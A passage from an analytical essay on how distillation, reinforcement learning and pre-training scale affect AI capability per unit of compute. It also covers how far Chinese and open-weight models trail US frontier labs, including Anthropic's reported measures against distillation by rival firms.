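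Ho's other evidence on broad skills is indirect. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so he treats sixfold as an upper limit on the gain from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge.

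He concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed for a broad set of skills several-fold, but he would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller kept all of its teacher's skills. He also expects developers to need their own large-scale RL for reasoning in many different settings. He acknowledges that the evidence for the several-fold figure is thin, since one example saves tokens and the other saves parameters.

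### Who pays for the teacher

Suppose a teacher takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and a student reaches the same score with 10^24 FLOP. As with DistilBERT, the gain depends on how much of the teacher's cost the student has to bear:

| Cost charged to the student | Total FLOP | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training | 10^24 | 100 |
| Its own training and a tenth of the teacher's | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 9 |
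| Its own training and all of the teacher's | 1.01 × 10^26 | 0.99 |

If T is the teacher's compute, S is the student's and n is the number of students that share the teacher, the gain is

g = T / (S + T/n)

It takes 100 students to bring the gain up to 50. The shared figure is also an awkward measurement because it changes whenever someone trains another student. A model with a gain of 9 this year could have a gain of 17 next year just because the number of students rose from 10 to 20.

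Generating the answers takes little compute compared with training R1. R1 would use about 3 × 10^20 FLOP to generate 4.3 billion tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for its training. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers out of ten, generating them all would have taken less than a thousandth of the training compute.

The same calculation changes Scher's Qwen comparison. Counting only the smaller model's own training, compute fell 11-fold from Qwen2.5-72B to Qwen3-30B-A3B. But the flagship Qwen3-235B-A22B took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, based on its parameters and training tokens, which is six times as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Adding all of the flagship's compute reduces the fall to about 1.5-fold. Alibaba distilled six smaller models in this family, and adding only a sixth of the flagship's compute gives a fall of about 5.4-fold. Both adjusted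 figures are probably too low, since the flagship has its own users and the smaller base model was already about as good as the older one before distillation.

### The effect on a measured rate

Distillation can make catch-up progress look extremely fast. If the 10^24 FLOP student comes out six months after its teacher, the training compute needed appears to fall by a factor of 10,000 a year. If it comes out two years later, the factor is 10. The annual rate therefore depends on how long someone waited to use the same technique. A second student from the same teacher doesn't bring another hundredfold saving, so the rapid fall can't continue without other improvements.

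Distillation gives frontier progress no such boost, because the best model available for 10^26 FLOP is still the teacher. Guo and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that further advances may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

Distillation may have only a modest effect on published rates, since including distilled models hardly changed the Rosetta Stone paper's main estimate. But that estimate is based on models that set capability records, so it would leave out most of distillation's contribution to catch-up.

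One objection is that distillation also helps companies at the frontier, because a laboratory can distil its own largest model into the one it sells. Suppose the teacher uses 1 trillion parameters for each token and the student uses 100 billion. The student saves about 1.8 × 10^12 operations on every token it writes, so after about 560 billion tokens the savings equal the compute used to train it. The laboratory could then afford to train a teacher too expensive to offer to the public, and its customers would get a better product for the same price. Distillation would therefore raise the capability available at a given cost of use, even if the best capability for a given training budget stayed the same.

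A laboratory also has more ways to distill its own models than an outsider who can only buy the teacher model's output. It can use the teacher's full token probabilities, and it can train teacher and student together. Ho gives the example of Llama 4, for which Meta developed some smaller models alongside a much larger one, so that they were trained on as much data as the large model. He thinks outsiders would find this hard to copy.

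Distillation can improve even the strongest model. The intermediate version of R1 that wrote DeepSeek's examples scored 74.0% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 78.1% after the team fine-tuned it on those examples with the wrong answers removed. This filtering gave the new model information that the old one's raw output lacked. The gain was only about four points on a 30-question test, and it built on a large base model and an earlier round of RL that DeepSeek had already paid for. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) proposes another distillation method, ExOPD, which aims to train students that outperform their teachers.

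## Whether a smaller base model limits what post-training can reach

If further advances need stronger base models, as Guo and colleagues suggest, a firm that can't pay for a large pre-training run may be unable to make some of them. This could mean that no amount of RL on a smaller base model will produce certain abilities, or only that producing them that way is more expensive. The evidence is much better for the second possibility.

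### Why rare successes matter

With a pass-or-fail score, RL can strengthen only what a model already gets right some of the time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts include at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, a batch of 64 attempts will include a success about 47% of the time. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, that chance falls to about 0.06%, and even a batch of 1,024 attempts would include a success only about 1% of the time. A larger pre-training run that raised the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 would make a nearly useless training problem useful.

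This argument is a little too simple. With 10,000 such problems and 64 attempts at each, the model would still succeed about six times, and what it learned from those successes might help with the rest. Hard problems also tend to have easier parts. Suppose a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so that it solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts. If RL on simpler problems raises each step to 80%, the model will solve the whole problem about a third of the time without having trained on it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) likewise argues that practice on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build complex chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

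### Base models given many attempts

The best-known evidence for a limit comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RL-trained versions of the same models on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved in 256 attempts fell.

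Lucky guesses explain little of this. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. The base model had correctly answered 25 such problems from a set of school mathematics questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The same pattern appeared in programming tasks, where guessing rarely succeeds.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably and doesn't give it new ones. (That is still very valuable in practice, because someone who receives 128 answers has to work out which one is right.)

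Two of their other results weaken the case for a limit set by size. With each of the six RL algorithms the team used, the RL-trained model's score with one attempt was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's score with 256 attempts, so there was plenty left to gain before the base model's limit would matter. In addition, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its own base model at every number of attempts. A network of that size could evidently learn to solve those problems, although it had not learned to do so through RL on its own attempts. The distillation was possible only because DeepSeek had already trained a much larger teacher.

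### Evidence that RL adds new abilities

A model can learn to solve new problems during RL even as the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others as training went on. When the researchers restricted the updates to the hardest group of problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

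However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Some of the abilities that seem new may therefore have been present already but rarely shown.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They began with a small image classifier because they could control all its training data. They pre-trained it on data in which some classes were common and others rare, then ran RL with a reward for each correct label. RL on the common classes reduced the number of images the network could label correctly within several attempts. RL on the rare classes increased that number at first but eventually reduced it too, because the network forgot the common classes. A network that started RL with random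 weights showed no such decline.

They found a similar trade-off in language models trained on easy and hard reasoning problems. Hard problems did the most to extend what the models could solve, but long training on them damaged performance on easy ones. The gains are visible in subjects that the base model's training barely covered, because there is little to forget, but forgetting can cancel them out in mathematics, which that training covers heavily. This fits the problem-by-problem counts in *Understanding Diversity Collapse* and suggests that part of the decline Yue and colleagues observed comes from the training recipe and could be avoided.

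Researchers still disagree about whether RL creates new abilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RL improved models by changing their final outputs, without changing their internal representations of arithmetic errors. This supports the view that RL mostly sharpens existing ability, at least in arithmetic. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes an emerging consensus that RL improves reliability where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of that model's abilities.

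Training design also affects where that edge lies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that the problems that most need new reasoning provide no signal, and proposes a curriculum (a planned order of training tasks) to get around this. Another way is to give partial credit. Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem that it solved in about 4% of attempts. A pass-or-fail reward raised the success rate only to 10%, while credit from another model for each of five correct steps raised it to 92%.

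This case is very favourable to partial credit because the researchers knew the solution, wrote the five steps themselves, and tested the model on the problem it had trained on. Even then, a version first trained never to give the right answer scored 0%, although it relearned some of the steps. The experiment also complicates the simple argument about rare successes, because a 4% success rate was too low for a pass-or-fail reward to work well here, while about 3.5% had been enough for a different model to learn the film quotation.

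### How RL amplifies rare worked solutions

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) gives a theory of why RL can work so quickly once the right behaviour exists. The task is to find the parity of a string of bits, meaning whether the number of ones is odd or even. The training text contains short examples that give only the answer and long ones that work through the string one bit at a time.

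Models easily learn to work out the parity through a long solution, but find it extremely hard to do in a single step. After pre-training, a model therefore writes a long, correct solution about as often as such solutions appeared in its training text, and otherwise guesses. When long solutions made up a quarter of the text and the strings had 50 bits, the model's most likely answer was no more accurate than chance, even after about ten million examples. RL then raised its accuracy to nearly perfect with a small number of further examples.

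Here, long solutions are always right and guesses are right half the time, so if training keeps only the correct attempts, the ratio of long solutions to guesses doubles in each round. A model that starts with 1% long solutions has a ratio of 1 to 99. After seven rounds the ratio is 128 to 99, and long solutions are in the majority.

Starting from 1 in 100,000 would still take only 17 rounds. The first round would be hard to get working, because a batch of 3,200 attempts would have about a 3% chance of containing a long solution. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the whole process is efficient as long as the share of worked solutions in the text does not shrink exponentially as the strings get longer.

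One theory is that pre-training alone fails because the model sees too few examples, not because it has too few parameters. Under this theory, a base model needs to have seen and learned the worked solutions, and a bigger model helps only if it learns them from fewer examples. The theory assumes that the training text contains correct solutions, so it doesn't cover problems whose solutions nobody has written out.

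### Changing the base model and keeping the RL recipe

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess for the most direct test, in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning in chess moves. They then applied the same RL recipe to checkpoints of four model sizes, taken at various points in pre-training. The models had to solve puzzles with one correct move at each turn.

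Models that predicted human games better after pre-training solved more puzzles after RL. The rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute grew, whereas it should have fallen if RL could make up for a weak base model. Models trained on more games also improved faster during RL. Model size had a smaller effect than the amount of training text.

As the total compute budget grew, the best results on puzzles solved in one attempt came from giving RL a larger share. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5% to 32%. But RL barely improved the larger models' success within 16 attempts, and additional pre-training often helped more.

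On hard puzzles, RL sometimes moved a nearly absent correct move, which Shen and colleagues define as one with a probability below 5%, into the model's top three choices. It also strengthened wrong moves. A move with a 5% probability would appear at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time, so many of these cases are consistent with the view that RL needs occasional successes to build on.

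They found the same general pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. With longer pre-training, the model improved faster during RL and scored higher afterward.

A base model's training text can affect how much it gains from RL more than its size does. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics both before and after RL, but it gained no more from RL than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training substantially raised its gain from RL. The extra text increased the smaller model's pre-training compute by about 20%, while the larger model took four times as much compute as the smaller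 one did without that text.

Bansal and colleagues also found that applying RL directly to a base model raised its success rate with both one attempt and 32. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, RL raised the success rate with one attempt but lowered it with 32. They suggest that fine-tuning causes the narrowing that others have attributed to RL. But Yue and colleagues saw narrowing in mathematics even when they applied RL directly to base models. The number of attempts may explain the difference, because some of their base models overtook the RL-trained versions only when given hundreds of attempts.

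Khatri et al. and Tan et al. both found that larger base models tend to gain more from RL, but size alone doesn't determine the result. With the same RL recipe, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached about 50% on Tan et al.'s test problems, while a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached about 59%.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Two models that OpenAI released in 2025 provide a rough test at a much larger scale. GPT-4.5, released in February, was made mainly by scaling up pre-training and had no reasoning training. GPT-5, released in August, is a reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including programming.

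GPT-4.5 didn't last long as a product. It cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reported at its launch that OpenAI was still deciding whether to keep offering it to developers. OpenAI later removed it from ChatGPT's web menu, according to a headline in the *‘GPT-4.5’ directory*, a list of links on the writer Gwern's website.

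Epoch AI explains the change of direction with illustrative figures rather than OpenAI's actual spending. In its example, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Reasoning techniques made tripling post-training spending at least as useful as tripling pre-training spending, and the extra cost would be $4 million for post-training instead of $400 million for pre-training. By the same rough estimate, OpenAI could match GPT-4.5 with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training. The figures leave out experiments, which probably made GPT-5 more compute-intensive than GPT-4.5 overall.

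OpenAI could have applied reasoning training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too long, because experiments on a large model are slow and expensive and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. The comparison is therefore between a large base model without reasoning training and a smaller one with it, and it shows that post-training can outweigh a big difference in pre-training on some tasks. It doesn't show whether the larger model could reach a higher level with the same post-training, because OpenAI didn't release such a version of GPT-4.5.

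GPT-4.5 wasn't a failure of pre-training. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* (Chow and Gross-Whitaker, 2025) used Meta's eight Llama 3 text models to estimate how well a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute should perform. GPT-4.5 roughly matched or exceeded that estimate. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from nearly two years of better methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, those methods alone would be worth up to another ninefold increase in compute, so merely matching the estimate would be disappointing.

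GPT-5 may also have benefited from GPT-4.5. Before GPT-5's release, *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, listed distilling GPT-4.5 into a smaller model as one of OpenAI's options, though it considered another option slightly more likely. This is speculation, but if OpenAI did use GPT-4.5 as a teacher, GPT-5 would depend on the larger pre-training run, and its own training compute would understate the compute needed to make it.

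### Whether larger pre-training runs pay again

Epoch AI expected the shift away from large runs to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers can increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from $2 million, post-training would match $200 million of pre-training in eight months. Tripling either one would then cost the same, which would remove the main reason for neglecting pre-training. In September 2025, Epoch forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It said the forecast could fail, for example if good training text or RL tasks ran short.

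Chip supply was a second constraint. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably many more, for months. Josh You doesn't expect a new run of that size before 2027. The article relies heavily on Epoch AI, so it isn't independent of Epoch's own work.

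These are forecasts, and the evidence that larger runs have begun to bring worthwhile gains again is mostly indirect. The chess experiments suggest that better pre-training and more RL work well together, as OpenAI predicted in *Introducing GPT-4.5*. But the experiments used at most a few times 10^20 FLOP, about a millionth of the run that You describes. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because high scores alone can't show how much pre-training contributed.

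Comparing models without reasoning training would be more informative. One commenter on *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong discussion, estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times as much pre-training compute as Kimi K2, a non-reasoning model from China. After adjusting for Kimi K2's more efficient design and less efficient proportions, the commenter puts GPT-4.5's advantage at 70 to 140 times. Testing both models on a wide range of tasks would give some idea of how much the extra compute helped, although the two companies' data and methods also differ.

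### Abilities that depend more on the base model

Factual recall probably depends most on pre-training. A model can't work out the birthplace of a minor poet by reasoning, and a failing score shows only that a guess was wrong. A larger model trained on more text has more chances to learn such facts and more parameters to store them in. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* calls GPT-4.5 its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet", which is consistent with this, though OpenAI is describing its own product. The weaker factual knowledge of OpenAI's mini models is further evidence. A search engine makes the limitation less serious, and search was one of the tasks on which Epoch AI judged GPT-5 to be better.

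Competition mathematics and programming seem to depend less on model size. The problems break down into steps, and a program can check the answers. Small distilled models score well on all but the harder tests. Even here, the base model must have been trained on enough relevant text to succeed occasionally.

A larger pre-training run improves a model in many subjects at once, which is harder to do with post-training. When Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the models improved on mathematics tests they hadn't seen, but only slightly on programming and science. The larger models became worse at logic puzzles. A firm with a small base model may therefore need separate tasks and training for each subject.

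It is less certain whether a small base model limits long chains of planning. After RL, the chess models considered more candidate moves and chose better ones, but they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. Shen and colleagues examined this in detail only in models with 20 million and 50 million parameters, so the cause could be the models' size, the short examples used in fine-tuning, or too little RL.

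## How firms with less compute fared in 2025 and 2026

Chinese firms and developers of open-weight models come closest to testing whether better methods can replace compute. The two groups overlap, because most leading open-weight models now come from China. These firms have much less compute than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Anthropic and the US government accuse several of them of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

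### The compute gap

According to Anson Ho's April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The Economist article in the Hindustan Times reports that each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors together.

Some of these firms pre-train their own models as well as fine-tuning other companies'. DeepSeek pre-trained the base model behind R1. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and is the largest open-weight model, according to Moonshot. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model* describes a mixture-of-experts design with 896 experts, of which 16 are active at a time.

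Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several slightly older models and scored them on its capabilities index:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 144.9 |
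| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

All four Chinese models used less compute than GPT-4 and scored about 20 points higher. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after its release, using about an eleventh of the compute. In that time, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of only 1.7 if methods improve threefold a year, or by a factor of 3 at Ho's guess of tenfold a year.

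A factor of roughly 4 to 7 remains unexplained. Moonshot may have had better methods than OpenAI, learned from other firms' models, or tuned Kimi K2.5 for benchmarks. Part of the factor could also come from errors in the compute estimates, since Epoch AI rates its figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max as speculative.

Final training runs account for only part of the gap, because developers use most of their compute for experiments. The leaders also have a growing advantage in post-training. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. (The Economist printed similar figures without a source.) The amount of compute used for pre-training would not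 necessarily shrink, because if total compute grew tenfold, 7% of the new total would be slightly more than 67% of the old one. But a firm with little compute can no longer count on keeping up in post-training, which used to need much less of it.

### Inventing methods and copying them

Ho considers three ways to make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute: inventing better methods, copying the rival's methods, and learning from the rival's models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the firm with less compute more than its rival. A new technique that doubles every firm's efficiency leaves the gap at tenfold.

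A shortage of compute encourages invention because it gives researchers a reason to look for savings, and because a risky idea costs less to try in a smaller run. DeepSeek's researchers developed the RL method GRPO and multi-head latent attention, a design that cuts the memory a model needs while it answers.

Ho nevertheless expects the richer firms to invent more. They can run more and larger experiments, and some methods bring bigger gains in bigger runs. They can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Qian adds that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

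Kimi K3, released three months after Ho's essay, is probably the best counterexample. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that only days before the release, SemiAnalysis had said Chinese developers had too little compute to reach the frontier. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder, then credited Moonshot's small team with making up for much of its compute deficit through research on RL, model design and data.

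Moonshot claims that its new design improves scaling efficiency about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That would be fast for changes in design alone, but it is below the usual threefold estimate for pre-training as a whole. Other firms can study the design because Moonshot released the model's weights.

Copying a method is often quicker than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes with much less compute. Epoch AI guesses that training o1 took 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek's R1.

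Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Even a firm that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed the need to do their own research.

Richer firms can also copy poorer ones, especially those that publish their weights. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Nathan Lambert (2026) sees an advantage for China because its developers build openly on one another's work, while American researchers share secrets privately. This openness should help Chinese firms keep pace with each other, but it helps them less against American firms, which can read the same papers.

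### Learning from a rival's outputs

Distillation favours the firm that is behind, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. A follower can also collect a lot of data from the leader's model. Ho estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, more than 20 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models.

Ho concludes that the several-fold saving from distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in compute without closing it. A fourfold saving, for example, would reduce it to the equivalent of a 2.5-fold gap. Leaders could also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. Ho doesn't rule out a follower catching up completely, especially after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

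### The lag in months

Most estimates of the lag measure the time between an open-weight model's release and that of the first closed model to reach the same score. Using this method, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A lag in months is less precise than it looks because the best score rises in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, a difference well within the index's margin of error, it would have matched GPT-5, from August 2025, and been more than eight months behind.

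The measured gap depends even more on the choice of tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the frontier. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI put models and tasks on a single scale, much as the Rosetta Stone paper did. It gave equal weight to five fields and chose its tests before seeing the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall capability came out close to that of GPT-5. Its scores, in per cent, were much further behind the leader's on some tests than on others:

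| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 97 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security challenges) | 71 | 32 |

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are not public, so developers can't easily tune a model for them, which may explain some of the pattern. But the public science and mathematics tests are also too easy to show much of a gap, since both models score at least 90%.

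A change to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in late October had a similar effect. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of the index's weight. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight one grew from 3 points to 12. The gap was 26 points when counting only models whose weights were already available. Artificial Analysis also gave more weight to long agentic tasks, so the effect of private questions alone is unclear.

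The most recent general figures are much lower than CAISI's. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's new Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched one that was then 64 days old. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

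By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, though neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it is lowest on release day. Raschka also counts from the release of the weights, although Artificial Analysis had already scored Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Developers of closed models may likewise have reached a score long before they released anything.

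SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about open models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras and use different tests for each. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. In the agentic era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

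Three eras are little evidence for a trend, and the last one fits only if the shorter of its two figures is used. The result also depends on the tests. Raschka counts R1 as matching o1-preview at its release in January 2025, 130 days behind. Cloutier and colleagues think only the updated R1 matched it, in May, after almost twice as long. They also measure the time taken to match the first strong model of an era, rather than the gap to the current leader.

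In cybersecurity, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's measure. The tests differ, so these figures can't show whether the lag grew again. Models that are months behind can also score far lower. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on one set of difficult software vulnerabilities, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

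None of these measurements separates pre-training from post-training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tried to judge the two separately in *On Kimi K3*, a July 2026 post. He put Kimi K3 at least four months behind overall, and most likely six, "with the post-training closer and the pre-training farther out". This would fit with distillation helping post-training more than pre-training, but it is one experienced user's impression.

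### How a steady lag can hide a growing compute gap

Lambert wrote in February 2026 that the lag was holding steady at about six months. He was surprised that the leaders' much larger resources hadn't widened it. But a steady lag in months doesn't mean the compute gap is steady.

Suppose that the leader trains with R times as much compute as the follower, and that distillation makes the follower's compute go e times as far. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of G each year. If capability depends only on effective compute, the lag in years is

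log(R / e) / log G

With a compute gap (R) of 10 and a fourfold saving from distillation (e), the lag is 4.4 months if training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, which makes G 12. If the compute gap doubles to 20 and nothing else changes, the lag rises to 7.8 months. If the saving from distillation doubles too, the lag stays at 4.4 months, and the follower would look as close as before even though it depends twice as much on the leader's models.

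Faster progress at the frontier can also hide a growing gap. If G rises from 12 to 20, a follower with a twelfth of the leader's compute is 4.4 months behind, the same lag that a follower with a tenth had before. Mowshowitz makes this point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, though progress per month was now faster. This fits Epoch AI's index, which has risen faster since April 2024.

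Ho's data suggest that the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. There is too little information on total compute budgets to tell how the gap in those has changed, but he guesses that the overall gap hasn't changed much. He thinks it could well grow over the next few years, because American firms are building very large data centres while export controls limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy. The leaders can also use their own best models to speed up their research. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between the two countries may already be widening.

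### Restrictions on distillation

In late 2026, American developers began to limit distillation much more strictly, which provides a partial test of how much it matters. The background is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September. According to the Hindustan Times article, Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these counts for four of the firms:

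| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of this total. For comparison, 180 million messages is about 225 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Nobody outside the firms knows how many of the messages ended up in training data. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude for research and building its training systems.

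These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the firms it accuses. The US government supports the general charge. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that American agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, named six Chinese developers in an advisory on 8 September. China's commerce ministry replied that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

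On 12 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that, on early evidence, new safeguards had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, gives the same result as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects. It has said that the measures may not work for long, and according to the Hindustan Times article, they could cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue.

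A 99% cut would reduce 180 million messages to 1.8 million, still more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its student models. That might be enough to improve a model in a few subjects, but matching a frontier model overall takes far more. Firms also keep the data they have already collected and can turn to other developers' models for more.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, a Washington research group, estimates that the Chinese lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The Hindustan Times article doesn't give his method. At the 12-fold annual growth used above, a doubling would mean that distillation had been reducing the compute needed by a factor of about 1.9 for a three-month lag, or about 3.5 for a six-month lag. These savings are near the low end of the several-fold saving that Ho expects. Both estimates are informed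 guesses, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

The lag measured in December can't confirm Khan's estimate. Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi K3.1 Pro by late October, so Moonshot must have done most of the model's training before the new safeguards could have had much effect. Any slowdown should appear in models trained afterwards.

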